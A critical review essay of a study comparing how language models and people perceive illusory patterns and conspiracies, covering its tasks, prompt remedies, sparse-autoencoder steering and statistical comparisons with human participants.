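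Multiplying the two ratios can also overstate the evidence, because it assumes that the visits and the price rises have no common cause other than price fixing. A flood could cause both by driving the owners' families out of their homes and increasing the demand for builders.

The promotion story has a similar weakness. The reader monitors everyone's email, and with enough employees, the number of messages somebody sends the boss will often jump on an important day. If 20 colleagues each have such a jump on one day in 50, the chance that at least one of them has it the day before the meeting is 33 percent. Seeing a jump by any one of them can then at most triple the odds that a colleague was involved. A reader who initially put that chance at 25 percent should end up no higher than 50 percent, which corresponds to a rating of 4, so the ratings of around 6 are harder to justify for this story.

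#### How investigators treat such evidence

The builders' story resembles a real problem in competition law, because companies that fix prices rarely leave a written agreement. According to the OECD's *Prosecuting Cartels without Direct Evidence of Agreement* (2009), all countries use circumstantial evidence in cartel cases. This includes evidence of communication, such as records of suspects' travel to a common destination, and economic evidence, such as simultaneous and identical price increases. The OECD considers economic evidence almost always ambiguous, since companies may raise prices independently, and recommends weighing all the evidence together instead of item by item.

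The story contains weak evidence of both kinds: a stay at the same inn and parallel price rises. This evidence would not prove a cartel, because there is no record that the owners themselves met, but it would give an investigator good reason to look further. Real conspiracies occur, and some stay hidden for a long time. *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?* describes one that came to light only after activists stole evidence from an FBI office.

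#### Why the story mentions the inn

Readers also know that somebody wrote the story. Unrelated events are common in daily life, but a story of a few sentences has little room for irrelevant details, so a reader may reasonably assume that the emails and the inn matter. The question strengthens this impression because it is about how those two events are connected.

This cue may be especially strong for language models because they learned from texts whose writers mostly chose their details for a reason. A test could hide the increase in emails among 30 other entries in an office log and ask the models for several possible reasons for the refusal. If the ratings dropped sharply, the models would have been responding largely to how the story was told.

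### People read the same words

These arguments weaken the case for 4 as the correct answer, but they do not explain why the models differ from people. People saw the same scale and the same selected details, and many presumably also know that companies sometimes fix prices. Their answers still averaged 4.34, while five of the models averaged more than 5.5.

Under the evenly spaced conversion, the human average corresponds to a probability of roughly 56 percent, the models' average to 73 percent and GPT-5.2's to 87 percent. If they all started from the same probability, whatever it was, the average model treated the coincidences as about twice as strong evidence as people did, and GPT-5.2 treated them as more than five times as strong.

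The models and people may have started with different probabilities, however. A model trained on many reports about cartels could estimate that price fixing is more common than most people think, and that estimate could be right. People may also avoid the upper end of the scale even when they are fairly sure. The altered stories could settle whether they do. If people gave only 5.5 to the version with direct evidence, their 4.34 for the ambiguous one would be less cautious than it looks.

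Stories with a clearer answer would help more. Whitson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Regulatory Focus and Conspiratorial Perceptions*, used one about a bankrupt bank. A government investigation finds no misconduct and blames strong competition. The only evidence for a cover-up comes from a disgruntled former janitor, who vaguely remembers overhearing executives discuss how to hide losses. A rating well above the middle would be hard to defend, because the story includes another explanation for the bankruptcy and the only witness is a poor one. Whitson and Galinsky's superstition stories would be clearer still, since knocking on wood can't plausibly make a meeting succeed. Mai and colleagues used neither kind of story.

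### Belief in well-known conspiracy theories

Other researchers have tested whether chatbots endorse existing conspiracy theories. In November 2024, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues asked chatbots including ChatGPT, Copilot and Grok about nine such theories (*Just Asking Questions*, 2025). Some questions were neutral and others were leading, such as "Why did the CIA kill JFK?" The safeguards differed markedly between chatbots and between theories, and seemed strongest for theories that were racist or about national traumas such as the attacks of 11 September 2001.

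A model can answer these questions well because its training text contains many rebuttals, or because its developer trained it to be careful with the topic. Neither helps it interpret an unknown colleague's emails, so it could reject every famous conspiracy theory and still infer a plot from the promotion story.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans, and found that the models could substantially raise or lower belief in it. The researchers told the models which side to take, so the result doesn't show what the models would have concluded themselves.

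*Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?* (Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales, 2025) is the closest study to Mai and colleagues' task. Corso and colleagues had four open models rate 126 statements from psychological questionnaires on a scale from 1 to 5. Most of the statements were about a general conspiratorial outlook. One was that events which seem unconnected are often the result of secret activities. People in an earlier study had rated it 2.88 on average (converted to the same scale), while Corso and colleagues report 3.8 for the models. But the models agreed less than people did that secret organisations greatly influence political decisions (3.0 compared with 3.62).

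The higher figure for hidden connections supports Mai and colleagues' result only weakly. Corso and colleagues call the comparison descriptive, and their figures for the models seem to be averages over groups of similar statements, whereas people rated a single statement. The questionnaire also presents no events to judge, so a high rating can't be shown to go beyond the evidence. In van Prooijen and colleagues' experiments, people who saw patterns in coin tosses also believed somewhat more in conspiracy theories, so the two tendencies may be related in people. Whether they are related in models is unknown, because Mai and colleagues tested different models from Corso and colleagues.

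## What reduces the effect, and what changes inside the model

Mai and colleagues also tried to make the models' answers more neutral by changing the settings and prompts, then by directly altering the internal activity of three open models. Most of these changes made the answers more neutral. But neutral answers are not always better reasoned, because a model that processed the questions poorly would also split its choices evenly and give ratings near the middle of the scale.

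### Temperature, roles and written reasoning

Raising the temperature spreads a model's choices more evenly across the options but doesn't change which option it prefers. If GPT-4o's choice in the forest depended on a single random draw, a temperature of 1.5 would raise its minority-choice rate only from 5 to about 12 percent. Changing the temperature did not close the gap between models and people in the forest results, and five of the seven models tested also rated the ambiguous stories higher than people did at every temperature.

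The models also rated the stories higher on average than people did in all eight assigned roles, which varied gender, age, education and ethnicity. Overall, their ratings were about 16 percent higher. As in the choice tasks, the effect was stronger when models played a child than when they played an elderly person. A role adds no evidence about the emails or the builders, so the differences between roles mostly reflect how models portray children and old people.

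Mai and colleagues tested chain-of-thought prompting by adding "Let's think step by step" to the end of each prompt. The average gap between models and people shrank from 31 to 20 percentage points on the forest task and from 9 to 6 on the company task. In the stories, the models' average rating went from about 24 percent above the human average to 11 percent above it.

The forest prompt is a request for a general impression, so a model can write several steps of impressions instead of counting. A model that counts correctly still has to pick one of two tied groups. Mai and colleagues report the models' choices but not how often the models worked out the proportions, so it is unclear why the gap narrowed.

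### The reminder prompt

The next remedy was a reminder prompt, which Mai and colleagues tested on the DeepSeek model, Llama-8B and Gemma. For the two choice tasks, the prompt begins, "Choose based ONLY on the PROPORTION of positive statements, NOT the total number". It also contains instructions to label each statement as positive or negative, calculate each group's proportion of positive statements and choose the group with the higher one, plus a worked example showing that four positive statements out of five is the same proportion as 16 out of 20.

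For the stories, the reminder tells the model to be objective and analytical. It also tells the model to outline alternative explanations, weigh the evidence for and against, avoid overconfidence and acknowledge uncertainty when justifying its rating.

| | Communities, original | Communities, reminder | Companies, original | Companies, reminder | Stories, original | Stories, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
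| Llama-8B | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 5.94 | 4.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 4.14 | 3.44 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 5.12 | 3.80 |

The DeepSeek model responded best and chose almost evenly on both choice tasks. Gemma improved on the forest task but still chose the larger community about three times out of four. Llama's rise from 17 to 25 percent could be due to chance (P = 0.16, assuming about 100 answers in each condition).

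In the choice tasks, the reminder tests both how a model perceives the groups and whether it follows instructions. It states the rule and gives an example showing that lists of different lengths can have equal proportions, which is what the model is supposed to notice. A model that follows these steps shows that it can apply a rule, but not that it had misperceived the groups before.

A model could follow the reminder perfectly and still prefer Group A, because the reminder gives no instruction for equal proportions. Its labels may also make equal proportions look unequal. It describes positive statements as "helpful/kind/responsible", which doesn't clearly fit the three good deeds in Group B that do little for anyone else, such as running five miles a day. If those three aren't counted as positive, Group B's positive share falls from 69 to 46 percent. Group A has doubtful cases too, but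 relabelling one of its deeds changes its share by only 4 percentage points, compared with 8 for Group B.

The reminder for the stories has a similar problem. It is an instruction to acknowledge uncertainty, and a rating of 4 is labelled "uncertain". With the reminder, the DeepSeek model and Gemma ended up below 4, while people averaged 4.34 without it. Adding the reminder to the stories with direct evidence of a link could show whether it improves judgement. If those ratings also dropped sharply, the reminder would only be making models more reluctant to give high numbers.

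Prompts of this kind work better against some biases than others. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models on eight cognitive biases and found that more detailed prompts improved resistance by up to 14.9 percent in most cases. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that instructions against bias greatly reduced the tendency to pick the first option in a list, but slightly worsened judgement biases such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. On the number series, telling the models they could answer "random" removed most false rules for most of them.

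### How a sparse autoencoder works

Mai and colleagues then asked what the reminder changes inside the models. A language model represents each piece of text, or token, as a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama 3 8B), which it updates layer by layer. A single number usually has no clear meaning, because several unrelated things can affect it.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, much smaller network that tries to translate this list into more meaningful parts. Its first half, the encoder, turns the list h into a much longer list of feature strengths, z, most of which are zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original list from them:

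ĥ = Wz + b

Each column of W is one feature's direction, and b is a constant. For a sentence about a skunk stealing a berry, the active features might include one for theft and one for food, and the decoder would add their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

During training, the autoencoder minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises differences between the original list and the rebuilt one. The second adds up the strengths of all the features, which penalises the autoencoder for every feature it uses, and the number λ sets the size of that penalty. Autoencoders can be very large. Those trained for Llama 3 8B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) had 131,072 features, with roughly 80 to 320 active at a time.

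The autoencoder's features come without labels, so people have to interpret them. Mai and colleagues collected the tokens that activated each feature most strongly, with examples of the surrounding text, and used GPT-4o to suggest a category for each feature, such as "positive behaviors" or "rating scale". Two human experts then chose categories independently and agreed on 84 percent of the features, and a third settled the disagreements. The first two had both seen GPT-4o's suggestions, which may have made them agree more often.

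### What changed with the reminder

Mai and colleagues compared the two prompts by adding up each feature's strength over all the tokens, averaging the totals over many samples, then summing the changes within each category.

In the forest, features for negative behaviour became 9 percent more active in the DeepSeek model, 17 percent in Llama and 13 percent in Gemma. The ratio of positive to negative activity fell in all three. Mai and colleagues conclude that the models had been giving too much weight to frequent good deeds and that the reminder shifted their attention to the bad ones.

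They note that this ratio was above 2 in every model, but that alone doesn't indicate an illusion. The prompt contains 27 good deeds and 12 bad ones, so a model that registered every deed equally should have a ratio of about 2.25. The totals also combine both groups, so they do not show which group the model connects with the bad deeds.

The company task has the same limitation. Gemma's ratio of positive to negative activity was below 1, which Mai and colleagues relate to its preference for the company with fewer statements. But a general focus on bad news does not explain why a model would prefer one company over the other. Mai and colleagues also describe Gemma's illusions as "extreme" on all three tasks, although its company choices show no illusion on their main test.

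In the stories, activity increased the most for features in the "analytical framework" category and decreased for features representing scenario details. Mai and colleagues suggest that the illusion arises when a model focuses on the surface of a story instead of evaluating the evidence.

#### The reminder's own words

The text of the reminder may itself explain much of this shift. Mai and colleagues define the "analytical framework" category as features that track "analysis-oriented instructions for causal attribution", and the reminder is such an instruction. Their totals appear to cover the whole prompt, including the reminder, so these features should become more active even if the model processes the story in the same way.

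Dividing by the number of tokens, which Mai and colleagues did as a check, doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a feature responds with a strength of 1 to each of three words in a 150-word story. Its total is 3 and its average per word is 0.02. Adding a 50-word reminder that contains ten more such words raises the total to 13 and the average to 0.065, although the story hasn't changed.

In the forest, too, the reminder mentions positive and negative statements almost equally often. If each of the 27 good and 12 bad deeds contributes one unit of activity and the reminder adds five units to each side, the ratio of positive to negative activity falls from 2.25 to 1.9. Negative activity rises by 42 percent and positive activity by 19 percent, without any change in how the model processes the deeds.

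Mai and colleagues have evidence that the longer prompt alone did not cause the change. They wrote a placeholder of about the same length as the reminder. It asked for a clear answer and a short explanation but did not mention proportions or alternative explanations. In the forest, the placeholder produced smaller or inconsistent changes. In the stories, only the real reminder greatly increased the analytical features while reducing the scenario features.

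The fall in scenario features is harder to attribute to the added words, because extra text cannot lower a total that has no negative terms. If the totals cover only the prompt, the model must have represented the story itself differently after the reminder. Mai and colleagues could test this directly by comparing feature totals for only the words that both prompts share.

The placeholder can't show whether the analytical features respond to analysis or only to words about it, because it contained neither. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by using pairs of instructions that describe the same mental shortcut, one recommending it and the other warning against it. Researchers could do the same for the forest by telling one group of models that proportions matter and totals do not, and telling the other group the reverse.

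Features inside a model may respond to the vocabulary of analysis rather than to analysis itself. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They selected the 100 features whose activation differed most between written reasoning and ordinary text, then inserted a few of the words or phrases that most activated each feature into ordinary text. This was enough to activate 45 to 90 percent of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. For the DeepSeek model that Mai and colleagues also used, it was 77 percent on one dataset and 59 percent on the other.

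Ma and colleagues had another model look for counterexamples to 248 of the remaining features. For each feature, it found ordinary text that activated the feature and reworded reasoning that didn't activate it, so none qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Reasoning could still be spread over many features, but an increase in "analytical" activity is weak evidence that a model is analysing more.

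### Steering the models

Watching activity change does not show that it affects the answers. Mai and colleagues therefore removed the reminder and tried to imitate its effect by changing the models' internal activity, a method called steering. At each new token, they replaced the model's list of numbers h with

h′ = h + α Σ Δₖwₖ

The sum runs over the ten features whose activity the reminder changed most. Δₖ is the change in feature k's total, wₖ is its direction, and α is the strength of the intervention, set to 0.001. For example, if the reminder raised a feature's total by 400, steering would add 0.4 times that feature's direction. If the reminder lowered the total, steering would subtract a multiple of the direction instead.

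| | Communities, original | Communities, steered | Companies, original | Companies, steered | Stories, original | Stories, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 5.94 | 4.48 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 4.14 | 3.80 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 5.12 | 4.04 |

In the forest, steering raised the minority-choice rate by 18 to 29 percentage points, more than the reminder did in any of the three models. Llama chose the smaller community twice as often, but still well under half the time. Mai and colleagues measured answer quality using GPT-5 ratings and perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is to another model. They report a change of about 5 percent.

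Stronger steering made many more answers invalid. With α at 0.005, Llama's story rating fell to 4.06, close to the neutral baseline, but 32 of 100 answers were invalid. In the forest, 37 were invalid, and the minority-choice rate was only 0.36, almost the same as at the lower strength. Even very weak steering had a surprisingly large effect on the stories. The rating dropped from 5.94 to 4.89 at a tenth of the chosen strength and to 4.80 at half strength, so most of the change did not depend on steering strength.

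#### Controls

Mai and colleagues ran three controls on Llama-8B, using the forest task and the stories.

| | Communities | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.17 | 5.94 |
| Ten features that changed most | 0.35 | 4.48 |
| Ten random features | 0.29 | 5.31 |
| Random direction of the same size | 0.15 | 5.88 |
| Reversed steering | 0.19 | 5.98 |

A random direction of the same size had almost no effect, so not just any change of that size produces the results. But ten random features had two thirds of the effect of the chosen features in the forest and more than 40 percent of it in the stories. The difference between 0.35 and 0.29 in the forest could be due to chance, while the advantage of the chosen features is clearer in the stories.

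The random features also probably received a weaker push, because Mai and colleagues multiplied each feature by its own change in activity, and the targeted ten were the features with the largest changes. If both sets had been pushed equally hard, the difference between them might have been even smaller.

The reminder's effect may be spread over many features, so that any ten of them reproduce part of it. This would support the idea that steering imitates the reminder, but not the idea that a few identifiable features produce the illusion.

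Another possibility is that steering along features disturbs a model more than steering in a random direction. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, compared the two at the same overall distortion in a small Qwen model. Suppressing three features together led to placeholder text in seven of 72 answers, compared with six of 2,400 for random directions. Random steering therefore does too little damage to be a strict control, though it also made the model's vocabulary less varied.

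Steering could appear to reduce the effect just by damaging the model, because random answers average out to the neutral baselines of 0.5 for choices and 4 for ratings. Llama's story ratings did become about twice as spread out under steering, which is consistent with damage. But the reversed steering is evidence against this explanation, because it disrupted the model considerably, producing 37 invalid answers, and yet the valid answers hardly moved towards the baselines.

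The result of reversing the steering also counts against the idea that these features control the illusion. If pushing one way weakens the illusion, pushing the other way should strengthen it. The minority-choice rate could have fallen from 0.17 towards zero and the rating could have risen from 5.94 towards 7, but neither happened. The intervention may act somewhat like an added instruction, without removing whatever caused the original preference. The missing answers could also have hidden a change in the opposite direction.

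#### Which features mattered?

Mai and colleagues chose the ten features by how much they changed, regardless of category. Some may have tracked instructions or grammar, so the results do not directly test the explanations based on bad deeds and analytical thinking. A more direct test would steer only the analytical features, then steer the same number of instruction features at the same total strength.

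A large change in activity is also a poor guide to what a feature does. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that observed activity does not in general determine the effect of an intervention. In one example, Gemma gives "Turkish" a 35 percent probability as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the top feature in the paper's observational ranking barely changed this probability, while removing the 23rd raised it to 40 percent.

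Guo and colleagues instead calculate how sensitive the answer is to a small change in each feature, which takes one extra pass through the model per prompt. Features chosen this way had larger effects on new prompts than features chosen by correlation. For the forest task, researchers could calculate which features make "Group A" more likely than "Group B", then check whether those features are related to the number or quality of the deeds.

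Steering with well-chosen features can work. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features by matching them with users' tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They kept the features that scored well for their effect on the model's output and adjusted the steering strength for each one. The results were close to those of a standard method for retraining part of a model, but not as good as those from asking for the topic in the prompt.

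Even successful steering can have unintended effects. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) studies effects that vary between contexts and effects that spread to other features. Huang and colleagues reduced the share of biased answers by 26 to 32 percent with a related method that doesn't use an autoencoder. Llama performed almost as well as before on other tests, but one intervention lowered Qwen's performance by up to 19 percentage points.

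Mai and colleagues did not report whether an adjustment derived from one task also helps on another, or whether a steered model still recognises real patterns. The versions with unequal proportions and with direct evidence could be used to test the second question. A useful intervention should preserve a model's preference for a clearly better group.

### How reliable are the features?

It is unclear which autoencoder Mai and colleagues used for the DeepSeek model. In the main text they cite Llama Scope, a collection of autoencoders made for Llama 3.1 8B, but in the appendix they name an autoencoder for the chat version of Llama 3 8B and say they used it for both Llama-8B and the DeepSeek model.

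Reusing an autoencoder in this way can be reasonable. *saes usually transfer between base and chat models* found that autoencoders for base models often worked well on the corresponding chat models, and vice versa, although this failed for one version of Gemma. The DeepSeek model differs more from Llama 3.1, which it was built on, because its developers trained it to reason at length. Mai and colleagues could show how well the autoencoder fits by reporting how accurately it rebuilds the DeepSeek model's activity. Ma and colleagues used a more suitable autoencoder for the same model, trained on reasoning text.

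Even an autoencoder trained for the right model does not give a unique list of the model's concepts. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites research in which only about 30 percent of the features recurred when researchers retrained the same autoencoder from a different random start. The categories might be more stable than the individual features, since several features can track the same category, such as bad deeds. Repeating the analysis with a second autoencoder would test this.

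Korznikov and colleagues tested whether features have to be learned to look meaningful. They fixed parts of an autoencoder at random values, or kept them close to random starting values, and trained the rest. These versions scored 0.87 on a test of feature interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of targeted changes to a model's knowledge, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. People can therefore find sensible labels for features that may not correspond to the model's concepts.

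A label can also accurately describe the text that activates a feature but not the effect of steering it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a Qwen feature that was most active when the model pointed out that it was an AI. When they amplified it strongly, these disclaimers disappeared, and the model sometimes wrote like a contemplative philosopher instead. Steering a feature labelled "negative behaviors" might likewise have some effect other than making a model pay more attention to bad deeds.

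### Where the tendency comes from

Mai and colleagues suggest that the illusion might arise from impressions of frequency in the choice tasks and from attention to surface details in the stories. Their experiments show that the reminder changes both the answers and the model's internal activity, and that adding part of that change in activity can make the answers more neutral. These results don't establish what causes the illusion, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause, just as a calculator helps someone who adds badly, whatever causes the errors.

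Finding the origin would also require studying how the models learned the tendency. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) names three general sources of cognitive biases in models: human errors in the training text, the design of the network, and later training on human raters' judgements. For example, the design can favour particular positions in a text because the network processes each token using only the tokens before it.

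*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) compared how pretraining, later training data and randomness in training affect biases other than illusory pattern perception. Pretraining, in which a model first learns from large amounts of text, was the main cause, and randomness added only small variations.

This may not hold for illusory patterns. Llama-8B rated the original stories at 5.94 and the DeepSeek model rated them at 4.14, although the two come from closely related base models. Later training could have caused this difference, for instance by teaching the DeepSeek model to consider several explanations, but the base models also differ slightly. A clearer test would be to give the three tasks to one base model and to several versions of it that differ only in their later training. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so researchers would have to compare the probabilities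 the models assign to "Group A" and "Group B" instead of collecting written answers.

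## Whether models err more than people

Mai and colleagues conclude that language models often show stronger illusory pattern perception than people. The table compares people and models on the main tasks researchers have given to models. The last column shows whether people or models were further from the answer the researchers treat as neutral or correct.

| Task and standard | People | Models | Same materials? | Further from the standard |
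|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal communities (0.50) | 0.46 | 0.15 | Yes | Models |
| Companies (0.50) | 0.40 | 0.31 | Yes | Models on average, but not reliably |
| Ambiguous stories (4) | 4.34 | 5.37 | Yes | Models |
| Hiring game (0.25 for random hiring) | 0.84 | 1.39 | Same game, people tested in an earlier study | Models |
| Two independent causes (no link) | Saw a link | Mostly saw none | Same rules, given to models as one text | People |
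| Random number series | Not tested | 27% acceptable answers | No human baseline | Unknown |
| Useless drugs (0) | Not tested | 33 to 76 | No human baseline | Unknown |

Other researchers have given people drug ratings much like the ones in the last row, but Carro and colleagues say the methods differ too much for a fair comparison. On the task with two causes, most models did better than people, but a minority linked the causes as people do.

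### Comparing people and models directly

Mai and colleagues report tests of people and of each model against the neutral baseline, but not against each other. Comparing people with a model by whether each differs significantly from the baseline can be misleading. On the company task, people's rate of 0.40 is significantly below 0.50 and GPT-5.2's rate of 0.43 is not, but the difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance.

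A direct comparison uses the standard error, which measures how much a result would typically vary if the researchers repeated the study. The gap between people and models has a standard error of

√(SE_people² + SE_models²)

If the gap is more than about twice this number, chance is an unlikely explanation. The next table shows two versions of the comparison. The first applies only to these nine models. The second treats them as a sample of all the models that researchers might have tested, so disagreement among the nine adds to the uncertainty.

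| | Gap | In standard errors, these nine models | In standard errors, models in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal communities | 0.31 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Companies | 0.09 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Ambiguous stories | 1.03 points | 10 | 3.5 |

The gaps for the animal communities and the stories are far too large to be due to chance. The company gap could easily be due to chance, even for these nine models (P = 0.08). The last column is still somewhat optimistic, because the nine models are not a random sample. Four come from OpenAI, and three are Llama models or were built from one.

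The same calculation can be done for each model separately. On the forest task, all nine models chose the smaller community significantly less often than people did, although the result for Qwen is borderline (P = 0.04). On the company task, only GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama-4-Scout chose the company with fewer statements significantly less often than people did. Three models chose it more often than people did, but the difference is significant only for Gemma. On the story task, every model except GPT-3.5, Qwen and the DeepSeek model differed significantly from people.

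These models differ so much that their average does not describe any of them very well. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology (2025)* also found that models can differ substantially, and it argues that they cannot stand in for people in situations far from the models' training data.

### A hundred people and a hundred answers from one model

The roughly 100 people in each task differ in taste, mood and attention, whereas a model's disposition is much the same across all 100 of its answers. This difference matters a great deal when the answer is a choice between two options.

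Suppose that every reader of the forest statements scores how much better Group A seems than Group B and picks Group A if the score is above zero. The average score is 0.1, a weak preference for Group A. Differences in taste give people's scores a standard deviation of 1, and each reader's score also varies between attempts with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then 54 percent of people pick Group A, so their minority-choice rate is 0.46. A model with the average taste and the same variation between attempts picks Group A 84 percent of the time, so its rate is 0.16.

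These two rates almost match the real ones for people and for the average model. The numbers in the example are invented to fit, but they show that the forest gap could exist even if models don't prefer Group A more strongly than people do. The whole gap could arise because people disagree with one another while a model's answers mostly agree.

This explanation does not fully account for the models' agreement. If each model were like one person drawn at random, it would have a 54 percent chance of leaning towards Group A, and all nine would do so only about four times in 1,000. The models therefore share a preference more than people do, possibly because their training texts overlap. The agreement is a problem in itself for users, because a second model would usually give the same answer as the first, whereas a second person often would not.

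Researchers could test the explanation by giving each person the forest task several times, with new animals and deeds. If most people consistently chose either the larger group or the smaller one, the even split would come from people with firm but opposite preferences. If people switched back and forth, they would be more neutral than the models.

The stories are less affected, because an average rating does not become more extreme when people agree. The models' average of 5.37 is about 1.1 standard deviations above the human average. If people's ratings follow a bell curve, the average model is more suspicious than about 86 percent of people, and GPT-5.2 is more suspicious than about 98 percent.

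The hiring game avoids the problem in another way, by scoring each person's sorting separately, so disagreement between people about which group suits which job does not cancel out. Wu and colleagues report a 95 percent interval of 0.79 to 0.89 for people and 1.70 to 1.87 for Claude Sonnet 4 without written reasoning. Only the interval for Qwen with written reasoning, 0.72 to 1.05, overlaps with the one for people. These results are the clearest evidence that models can develop a stronger pattern than people do, though they concern hiring choices and not beliefs. Memory may explain some of the difference. A model's input includes the whole history of its hires, while a person who forgets which village the last good teacher came from will spread the jobs more evenly by accident.

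#### How little answers vary

Other studies have found the same lack of variation. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models (2025)* discusses earlier work in which a model gave exactly the same answer every time, which made it impossible to calculate an effect size. The paper found that sampling temperature is one of the main causes of the reduced variation.

Low variation can also make effects look larger than they are, because a common measure of effect size divides a difference by the spread of the answers. GPT-5.2 rated the stories 1.9 points higher than people did, which is two standard deviations of people's answers but about six of GPT-5.2's own. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments (2026)* cites large replication projects in which GPT-4 reproduced 73 to 81 percent of the main effects from published psychology experiments. Models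 in this research often produced larger effects than people, and significant results where the original studies had found none. Low variation would produce both, even if the models' average answers were no more extreme than people's.

Models' answers can also change too little when the question changes. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models (2025)* describes an experiment that changed the meaning of moral scenarios while keeping most of their wording. People adjusted their judgements, but the models rated the two versions nearly the same. Mai and colleagues' models did better in this respect, because their story ratings differed by about four points depending on whether the evidence was for or against a link.

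Collecting more answers to the same questions does not solve the problem. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) gathered 1.35 million answers about 20 moral dilemmas, but based the margins of error on the number of dilemmas, at most 18 for any comparison. Huang explains that the extra answers make individual estimates more stable but do not add degrees of freedom. By this standard, Mai and colleagues' main comparison with people rests on one set of animals, one pair of companies and two stories. More answers would show more precisely how a model responds to those materials, but not whether people and models would differ as much on others.

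### Who the people were

Each study tested a different group of people. Those who judged the two causes were 48 undergraduates at one university. Mai and colleagues used paid online participants but do not report their ages, countries or education. If most of these participants had used statistics at work, for example, they might be more cautious about coincidences than the general public.

*STREAM (ChemBio) (2025)*, a standard for reports on what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, asks developers who compare models with people to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the developers recruited them, and what resources they could use. It also asks for the human statistics and any differences between the human and AI tests. Mai and colleagues meet much of this standard. They report how many people took part and how they recruited them, and they gave people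 and models the same texts, with no time limit for reading. They don't report people's backgrounds or whether people could take notes, use a calculator or consult a chatbot. Even a little note-taking could matter in the forest, because it makes counting easier.

#### Careless answers

Paid participants may also rush. Mai and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check, but such checks miss some careless participants. Random answers average out to the neutral baselines, so these participants make the human sample look less susceptible to illusions than it is.

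Inattentive participants answering at random could not explain the larger gaps, however. If attentive people answered like the average model, about 90 percent of participants would have to be answering at random to produce the human results on the forest task, and about 75 percent on the stories. On the company task, about half would be enough.

The spread of the story ratings is further evidence against widespread random clicking. If people had answered the two seven-point questions at random, their averages would have had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, but the actual figure was about 0.95. People who picked "uncertain" just to finish the task would be harder to detect, because they would reduce the spread and pull the average towards 4.

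#### Answers from chatbots

Participants could also have pasted the task into a chatbot. Unlike random clicking, this would move the human results towards those of the models. If one in ten forest answers had come from chatbots that behaved like the average model, the remaining people would have split evenly, at 0.50, and their story ratings would have averaged 4.23 instead of 4.34. There is no evidence that this happened, but if it did, the true gap between people and models is larger than reported.

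### Have models seen the tasks before?

The experiments by Hamilton and Gifford and by Whitson and Galinsky are probably in the training text of many models, along with explanations of the illusions they are supposed to reveal. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2025) warns that a model may recognise a test and answer from memory, in which case its answers do not measure the intended trait. Lin's example is a personality questionnaire whose items appear word for word on the web.

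Recognition could push the results either way. A model that recognised the forest task might know that the groups are equally good and refuse to favour either, or it might imitate the people in the published experiments, who favoured the larger group. Mai and colleagues made recognition less likely by replacing the original human characters with animals and by mentioning recent years, such as 2024, in their company statements. The two stories stay much closer to the published versions.

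The eight new stories partly test whether familiarity with the original two raised the models' ratings. Llama-8B gave the new stories about 5.3, compared with 5.9 for the originals, and GPT-4o's ratings also fell, but those of Qwen and GPT-5.2 hardly changed. Familiarity might therefore have raised some models' ratings of the original stories, although the new ones may just be less suspicious. Familiarity does not explain GPT-5.2's high ratings. Without human ratings of the new stories, it is unclear whether the gap between people and models would have been the same.

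The random strings in some of Dettki and colleagues' prompts are a stronger safeguard, because a model cannot have learned to associate them with one another during training. Researchers could similarly invent new deeds for every trial in the forest scenario while keeping the proportions equal.

### Amplified biases in moral choices

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) made a larger comparison in a different field. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, they asked people and models how to act in realistic dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work. Their first study compared four models with 285 people from a representative US sample, a better-described group than Mai and colleagues' participants. Two later studies had 474 and 491 people.

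People tend to prefer harm that results from doing nothing to harm that results from acting. Cheung and colleagues found that this omission bias was stronger in the models. The models were also more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. According to 404 Media, people chose the altruistic option about half the time. In both cases, as in the forest result, people were divided and the models leaned one way, so the lack of variation between a model's answers may have contributed here too.

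Cheung and colleagues also found that most models, unlike people, tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased. A model with this bias may advise against an action when asked "Should I do it?" and in favour of the same action when asked "Should I refrain?" This is stronger evidence of an error than a preference for Group A or a rating above 4, because the two answers contradict each other regardless of which moral view is right or what a neutral answer would be.

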